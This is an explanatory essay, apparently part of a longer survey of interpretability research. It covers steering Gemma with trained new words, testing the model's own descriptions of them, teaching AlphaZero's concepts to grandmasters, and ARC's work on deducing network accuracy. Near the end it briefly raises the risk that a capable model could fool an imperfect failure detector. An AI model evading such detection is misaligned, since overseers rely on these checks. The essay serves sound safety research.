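Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, which corresponds to answers of about two sentences. The average over all seven concepts was 92%.

A new word isn't always the best way to get this control. On five of the concepts, ten examples in the prompt closed only 46% of the gap for Gemma, but 96% for the stronger model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another test used five more complex concepts from the AxBench benchmark, such as references to islands. For four of them, the new word did about as well as a prompt that described the concept in English.

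New words also don't combine as well as ordinary ones. Words trained with a single phrasing closed 77% of the gap on average when the researchers varied the request, and 52% when a request combined two new words. Training with more phrasings raised these figures to 86% and 76%.

All these concepts already had English descriptions. One experiment came closer to a concept that only machines have, "likely". A response was likely if a Gemini model gave it a higher probability than it gave a reference response. The researchers trained this word together with words for short answers and answers with more numbers. Gemma produced likely answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. It wasn't simply writing shorter answers, since only 4% were short when the request asked for likely answers with numbers. For shortness alone, however, examples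 worked better than the new word, at 92% against 74%.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had earlier used a new word to learn about a model's preferences. They had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word, good$_M$, on pairs of high- and low-scoring ones. Gemma gave its responses to requests for "extremely good$_M$" answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good$_M$". When the request was for a recipe, "extremely good$_M$" produced an effusive one and the negated version produced a refusal, even though training had never included a negated request. Refusals were often among the responses Gemma scored lowest, so the word did reveal something about its preferences, though the researchers could also have learned this by reading the scored responses.

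### Asking the model what the word means

Since the new word works in ordinary sentences, researchers can ask the model to explain it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call this self-verbalization. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as meaning responses with "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", although it had never been trained on a description of the word. Earlier studies had found something similar. For example, models trained to make risky bets became more likely to describe themselves as "risky".

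A description may be made up, so the researchers put it in place of the new word and measured whether it changed the model's behaviour in the same way. They call this test plug-in evaluation. They tested single synonyms and longer descriptions. To produce the longer ones, they asked Gemma twelve questions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense the answers into an instruction. The table shows how much of the gap each closed.

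| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Figures above 100% mean the effect was stronger than in the training examples. The synonym column shows the best of several attempts, so it overstates the typical result. Gemma's first synonym closed only 25% of the gap on average.

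Some of the synonyms looked wrong but still worked. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the one-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and reduced a tiramisu recipe to little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. Similarly, asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer produced some flattery, and asking for a "tiny" answer produced more errors.

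Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The evidence for "machine-only" is weak, because they report no test with people, who might also guess that a "lack answer" leaves things out. Gemma and Gemini are also both Google models, so a word that works on both may not work on other companies' models.

### How far to trust the description

Gemma's answer about "lack" shows that a description can be useful but false. The synonym worked, but the explanation that came with it falsely described the new token as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included an invented pronunciation.

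Many synonyms also seem to describe the embedding's starting point rather than what it learned. The word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None of them closed more than 5% of the gap. The word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap, so some of the synonyms' success may come from the starting word. The form of the request alone doesn't explain the effect, since asking for a "record" answer barely changed the number of sentences.

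Another weakness of the long descriptions is that Gemini wrote them after reading Gemma's answers, which could show the behaviour as well as describe it. For "like", Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that Gemini simply based its description on how often the word appeared.

Plug-in evaluation also measures only one property of the behaviour. The training examples for wrong answers came from a request for factually wrong or otherwise flawed responses. The long description was an instruction to give random words, strings of characters and truncated sentences. It scored 127% because the judge rated only how wrong the answers were. A description can therefore pass the test while producing behaviour quite different from the new word's.

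*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an essay on this work, acknowledges that nobody yet knows under what conditions models correctly describe what they have learned. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes an alternative, an assistant that doesn't rely on the model's own account. An encoder compresses the model's activations into a few concepts, and a separate decoder answers questions using only those concepts. The answers are therefore based on the activations, but someone still has to find out what the concepts mean.

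### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that people lack, because human chess knowledge is extensive and AlphaZero learned the game without it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the network that humans don't have.

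AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept explains the preference and that a direction $v$ in one of the network's layers represents it. They find this direction by solving

$$\min\|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for all }t\le T$$

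where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the inferior line. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, makes most entries zero. (Some further condition has to exclude $v=0$, which satisfies every inequality.) If the preferred line avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way.

Suppose the activations along the preferred line are (2, 1) and then (3, 1), while those along the inferior line are (1, 1) and then (1, 2). The direction (1, 0) gives 2 and 3 for the preferred line and 1 and 1 for the inferior one, so it qualifies. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second move, where it gives 1 for the preferred line and 2 for the inferior one. Because many directions can meet so few conditions, Schut and colleagues add more conditions by including inferior lines that branch off at later moves.

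*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the study's 2023 preprint, tests the method on labelled human concepts. In one layer, the inequalities held on 99% of new positions for concepts describing which pieces are on the board, and on 76% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish.

Most of the directions were of no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them:

- To find advanced ideas, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.
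- To find teachable ideas, they collected example positions for each concept and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on less than 20% of them. They trained this "student" on some of the examples and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- To find new ideas, they checked whether directions from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct $v$ better than directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

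Fewer than 2% of the candidates were left. A student trained on a concept's examples improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which suggests that the examples share something learnable. The novelty filter is less conclusive because it shows only that a pattern is less typical of human games, and players may know an idea they rarely use.

### What the grandmasters learned

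Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters who had all held a world championship title. They chose players at this level because a new concept has to be just within the learner's reach. Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts.

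| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for whole-number changes that add up to 11 and split in this way. The gain would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure implies.

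Schut and colleagues note that the gain may also have come from differences in difficulty between puzzles, or from the grandmasters simply learning to look for counterintuitive moves. A comparison with grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions could have tested this, but the study had no such group. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster wanted to put it in the first place. Later it gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because the pawn move has weakened the black king's position. In another puzzle for the same concept, White moves the queen to a better square and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical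 threats for long-term goals, but admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. One grandmaster still went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four, so a person can evidently get better at applying a concept that nobody can yet state.

### Teaching the interpreter

Ayonrinde (2025) argues in *Position: Interpretability is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* that a good explanation has to be faithful to the model, understandable to the person who receives it, and well communicated. Ayonrinde also argues that mechanistic interpretability concentrates on faithfulness and neglects the person. The proposed remedy is concept enrichment, which uses an AI system's representations to teach people new concepts. The names of its two forms, Pre-Explanation Learning and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation, suggest that people could learn the concepts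 before they receive an explanation or through questions and answers during it.

The AlphaZero study carried out only part of such a programme. The grandmasters learned from the network's examples, but nobody then used the concepts to explain to them how the network chooses its moves. For interpretability, the important test would be whether people who have learned a concept can follow an explanation they couldn't follow before.

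A simpler test is whether a person can recognise the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that teaches a chess concept by giving examples and quizzing a person to find gaps in their understanding. The person then predicts whether the concept applies to new positions. This would be more specific than the grandmasters' test, because a player can find AlphaZero's move for an unrelated reason.

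Such a study should also include a control group, as an experiment in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) did. Sixty people tried to learn ten concepts, each of which made lines of certain lengths more likely than others. Half saw two examples per concept that a neural network had chosen for teaching, and the other half saw two random examples. Average accuracy was 18% with the chosen examples and 8% with the random ones. The chosen examples helped, but most answers were still wrong, even though the concepts were far simpler than those in the chess study.

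### Does a word explain a mechanism?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. Plug-in evaluation can establish at most a version of behavioural faithfulness. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness, and count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful.

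The limitation arises because training searches for any input vector that makes the frozen model produce the desired responses. The model may well use some internal variable for flattery when it flatters people without being asked, but the new word doesn't have to act through that variable. Researchers could test whether it does by recording the activations the word produces and inserting them into runs without the word, as in an interchange intervention. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested only the model's responses.

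The AlphaZero vectors are closer to the mechanism because they describe activations inside the network. But the inequalities only show that a direction is correlated with the preferred moves. The 2023 preprint reports that strengthening the vectors for known human concepts made AlphaZero's moves fit those concepts better, which is evidence that the network uses such directions. How the network computes these directions from the board position remains unclear.

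The discrete logarithm was more useful for understanding networks that multiply modulo a prime, because researchers could use the rule that multiplying numbers adds their logarithms to work out what to look for in the weights. A word for flattery, or for answers to which Gemini assigns high probability, comes with no such rule.

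## Testing an explanation: deductive estimates of a network's accuracy

If researchers fully understood how a network works, they should be able to calculate how often it is right. In *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, therefore defines explaining a trained network as producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance. Such an estimate is deduced from the weights instead of generalised from sample runs. AlgZoo is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, which ARC published as test cases. The largest one that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters. ARC hasn't managed to explain one with 432 parameters, despite substantial effort.

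### Deducing an average

The average output of the two-neuron network for $|a-b|$ has a simple mechanistic estimate when $a$ and $b$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference $a-b$ is normal with variance 2, and a ReLU turns a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ into one that averages $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Each neuron therefore averages 0.564, and the output averages 1.128. If we instead estimated the average by running the network on 10,000 random pairs, the result would typically be off by about 0.009.

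ARC does not count extrapolating from samples as deduction. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a network with $n$-bit inputs for which a rough argument gives an average output of 0. The network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be only $100/2^n$, because nothing in the argument connects those 100 inputs to the rest. If the network really does always output 1, there should be a reason in its structure, and the estimate can rise to 1 only once someone supplies that reason. "Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, and one ARC researcher acknowledges in a personal overview that the concept isn't clear. According to the overview, researchers may choose at random which cases to examine, but they may not assume that the other cases are similar.

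ARC wants such estimates mainly to predict rare failures. Suppose a catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Measuring the combined probability by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

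### Error at equal compute

A mechanistic estimate can still be very poor. If a model has to choose between ten answers, we can estimate its accuracy as 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore compares the estimate's error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. With $N$ random runs, sampling has a mean squared error of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]}{N}$$

where $M(x)$ is the quantity we want to average, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, the variance is 0.045, and 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that takes as much computation as 10,000 runs has to be at least as accurate. An estimate for a single network could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered copies.

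ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always match sampling, given an explanation at most about as long as the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a rough argument predicts 50%. Detecting the difference takes about 10,000 random runs. If an explanation establishes that only ten of the bits matter, checking all 1,024 combinations of those bits gives the exact answer.

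As stated so far, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC's revised version requires accurate answers to randomly chosen questions about the network, and a short explanation can't list all the answers in advance. The principle is still a conjecture. According to Jacob Hilton of ARC, the evidence for it is mainly examples where it seems to hold, a lack of compelling counterexamples, and philosophical reasoning.

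### Surprise accounting

ARC also judges explanations by how much surprise they remove. A fact that had probability $p$ of being true by chance carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a coin that lands heads carries one bit. The total for an explanation is

$$\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have been otherwise. The second measures how surprising the network's performance still is to someone who knows those facts.

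ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit's two halves feed into a final gate, which outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If each output were decided by a coin flip, this result would carry 256 bits of surprise. The table shows how the total surprise falls as the explanation improves.

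| What the explanation points out | Bits spent | Bits left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, which lowers the surprise per input from 1 bit to 0.415 bits. Knowing only the pattern of NOT gates hardly reduces the total surprise. Knowing the pattern of AND and OR gates as well, however, lets us deduce that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other, so an OR of the two is always TRUE.

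ARC calls an explanation a full understanding if its total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Roughly, training has applied 40 bits if we would have to draw $2^{40}$ random networks to find one as good. An explanation with a higher total is probably missing some structure. Under this standard, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of memorised facts as long as no other explanation has a lower total.

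The method resembles the description-length principle behind parameter decomposition, and it has a similar weakness. The number of bits depends on which alternatives we consider, and there is no agreed rule for choosing them. For example, noticing the OR gate takes one bit if the gate could only have been an AND or an OR, but four bits if it could have been any of the 16 possible functions of two inputs.

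### A network with ten parameters

ARC has spent the most time on AlgZoo's recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They update their hidden state in the usual way and convert the final state into one score per position:

$$s_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(W s_{t-1}+U x_t),\qquad \text{scores}=V s_n$$

The position with the highest score is the network's answer. The inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution.

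The smallest of the networks that ARC discusses reads two numbers and has two neurons, which gives it ten weights. The second-largest of two numbers is simply the smaller one. ARC found weights that solve this task perfectly:

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

After the network has processed both numbers, its neurons hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, just as in the network for $|a-b|$. Position 1 gets the higher score exactly when $x_1$ is the smaller number.

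After rescaling its neurons, the trained network has the same input weights and the same signs everywhere else, but its other values are less tidy. Since each ReLU is either on or off, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the scores is linear:

$$\text{score}_2-\text{score}_1=a_1x_1-a_2x_2$$

Both coefficients are positive. In the four wedges away from the line $x_1=x_2$, we only need to know which coefficient is larger. For instance, where $x_1$ is positive and $x_2$ is much larger, $a_2$ is also larger than $a_1$, so the difference is negative and the network correctly picks position 1.

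The other two wedges contain the line $x_1=x_2$, where the right answer changes. The network's own answer changes where $a_1x_1=a_2x_2$, and it makes mistakes only between these two lines. In both wedges the coefficients agree to within about 1 part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048, so only nearly equal numbers can confuse it. A slope that is off by 1/2,048 turns a 45-degree line by half that many radians, and there are two such wedges. Normal inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the predicted error rate is

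$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2048}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. Nearly all the surprise lies in the explanation, since the estimate leaves almost nothing unexplained:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
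| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| The near-equality of the coefficients in two wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC may have counted four of these bits twice. In the wedge where $x_1$ is positive and $x_2$ is much smaller, only the second neuron is on at the end. The ratio $a_1/a_2$ is then the recurrent weight from the first neuron to the second, which ARC had already compared with 1. The same is true in the other three wedges, so 36 bits should be enough.

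ARC says the total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. But ARC didn't measure that amount, so whether even a ten-weight network is fully understood is partly a matter of judgement.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. It has so many regions that checking them one by one would take too many bits. ARC instead used approximate symmetries, which let a single check cover several similar regions. It produced two estimates that use different amounts of computation, and found that it could roughly match sampling. ARC is less certain that this amounts to a full understanding, but it learned enough to build a 99.99% accurate version by hand.

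The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC looked for features in its hidden state and found several. Two of the neurons depend almost entirely on the latest input $x$ and on each other:

$$h_2\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2+h_4),\qquad h_4\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(x-h_2-h_4)$$

The values on the right are those from before the update. Three more neurons build on these two:

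$$h_7\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2+h_4-x),\qquad h_6\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-x)$$

$$h_1\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2+h_4+h_6-h_7-x)$$

The trained weights are only approximately equal to 1, 0 and −1, but with these rounded values the five neurons respond to the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.1 as follows:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
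| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the running maximum, the largest number so far (or zero if every number is negative). Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number is below this maximum. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison but leaves out the previous number, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. ARC calls the maxima used by neurons 6 and 1 leave-one-out maxima. They are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. In the last row, neuron 1 leaves out 1.2 and compares 0.1 with 0.5, the second-largest number.

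ARC extended this idea into a handmade network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 neurons. It is 99% accurate, which is better than the trained network, though it uses more neurons. However, it doesn't explain how the trained network solves the task.

### What is missing

ARC describes three gaps in its account of the 432-parameter network. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have dense connections, so they don't form small circuits like the five above. Most of the trained neurons also have no known counterpart in the handmade network. The analysis also rounds off the weights without tracking the resulting errors, which matter more for more complex neurons. Because of these gaps, ARC has no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, so it considers the explanation incomplete.

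Checking every region isn't an option either. Each of the 16 neurons is on or off at each of ten steps, so there are up to $2^{160}$ patterns, although many can't occur. The weights fit on a page, but they can produce a huge number of cases that someone has to find a way to group, so the small number of weights doesn't necessarily mean that missing concepts are the obstacle. ARC expects a solution to combine features like the running maximum with the symmetry-based checks that worked on the 32-parameter network, mostly using an algorithm.

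ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network. The most detailed attempt is a series of online replies by Martin Keane, who sorted the neurons into comparators, "wave" neurons, "bridge" neurons and a few special cases. Keane found that the network makes no mistakes when every number except the two largest is set to zero. Keane also noticed that once we know which neurons are on at each step, we can combine the steps into a single linear map. Another reader showed that three quantities account well for the activations of four neurons: the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and the time since the largest appeared.

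Hilton asked whether Keane's argument could be turned into an estimate of the accuracy. This would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. In a later comment, Hilton called the progress "fairly marginal" and said the challenge was not much closer to a solution. The abstract of Hilton's talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (31 August 2026) still describes matching sampling as a "practical intermediate target" and announces no solution.

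### Proofs and the cost of certainty

A stricter approach is to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain level. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which ARC supported. They trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers and constructed several proofs about its accuracy. The longest proof checks every possible input and establishes the exact accuracy. The shortest guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 0%. The proofs between these extremes rely on the network's structure. A proof that uses more of this structure can guarantee a higher accuracy at the same length, or the same accuracy at a shorter length. A proof's length and guarantee therefore measure understanding without relying on whether an explanation sounds plausible. The accuracy guarantees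 for networks that combine permutations use the same idea.

A proof has to allow for the worst effect of everything it leaves unexplained, so many small effects that would normally cancel out can add up to a large error, as with the worst-case masks in parameter decomposition. ARC points out that the best bounds in the study got looser as the proofs got shorter, and concludes that guarantees of this kind won't work for large neural networks.

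ARC prefers to assume that parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason like this about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but that is the best guess because no one knows of a pattern that would make zeros more or less common. Gabriel Wu applied this approach to the transformer that Gross and colleagues had studied, approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds had.

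But such an estimate can be badly wrong if the errors are related. This is a real risk in trained networks, because training adjusts all the weights together. A proof would be valid whatever structure the network has.

### Starting with random networks

The assumption that parts are unrelated is safest for a network with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks with several layers, independent random weights and normally distributed inputs. The calculation for $|a-b|$ was easy because the input to each ReLU was normal. A ReLU's output is not normal, so in deeper networks the researchers have to track how the activations depart from a normal distribution.

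They do this with cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, updates them layer by layer, and reads off the mean at the output. In a network of width $n$, keeping cumulants up to order $K$ gives a mean squared error proportional to $1/n^K$.

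For a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that their best method needs about $1/n$ as much time as sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLUs. With 256 neurons per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, its most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating rare events: using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error below 30%. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in running time the method is often slower than sampling.

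ARC has since run a contest to improve on the method. According to Hilton, the best entries in the warm-up round seem to have fed cumulant estimates into trained networks, so they were not purely deductive. ARC then increased the number of hidden layers from 8 to 32, a depth at which its own algorithms do poorly.

None of this yet applies to the networks that people want to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the programme to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each training step as the much harder inductive step. The method keeps low-order cumulants, but training can make particular higher-order ones important, so the method would need advice about which of those to track. ARC hopes to build this advice by observing training. According to the personal overview mentioned earlier, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial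 example of turning structure into advice.

ARC also expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random layered ones, because recurrent networks use the same weights at every step. The 432-parameter network is both trained and recurrent, so the success with random networks is little evidence of how soon someone will solve the challenge.

### Does an explanation have to be intelligible?

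ARC doesn't expect people to read the explanations it is looking for. An explanation might be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it to produce an accurate estimate. ARC contrasts this with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers want. In *AlgZoo*, ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". But the summary of an earlier talk by Hilton, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

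One objection is that an accurate estimate might not help people understand the network. Suppose an algorithm deduces the figure of 95.3% for the 432-parameter network from a file of several hundred numbers that nobody can interpret. We would know that the accuracy follows from the weights, but we still couldn't say how the network finds the second-largest number. The file wouldn't be a reverse-engineered description either, because it needn't be shorter than the weights. The network would still be conceptually opaque, but that would no longer prevent us from predicting its performance.

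Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If the goal is to find out whether a system will fail once in a billion uses, a reliable number may be more useful than an explanation that people can understand but that leaves out the exceptions. Someone still has to define failure in a way a program can apply, though, and ARC acknowledges that a capable model might fool an imperfect detector. People would also have to trust the estimate without understanding the explanation behind it. ARC doesn't require the algorithm to verify the explanation, and relies instead on guarantees that the method is accurate on average.

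One of ARC's two measures, error at equal compute, doesn't take intelligibility into account. The other, surprise accounting, favours intelligible explanations indirectly because it counts every bit, and in the circuit example the explanation with the fewest total bits was also the easiest to understand. But a short description can be hard to read, like the zip archive that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention.

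Researchers who want human understanding can still use ARC's test to find out what they have missed. The running maximum and the leave-one-out maxima give a convincing explanation of the 432-parameter network, and it would have been easy to stop there if the test didn't require an estimate. But the test may be too strict as a measure of human understanding. One run of that network takes only about 2,900 multiplications, so an ordinary laptop can do 10,000 runs in a fraction of a second, and a deductive estimate has to match the result of those runs with no more computation. Gao and colleagues didn't derive the overall accuracy of their bracket-counting model, but they correctly predicted when it would make mistakes. People can therefore learn something true and useful about how a network works from an explanation that fails ARC's test.
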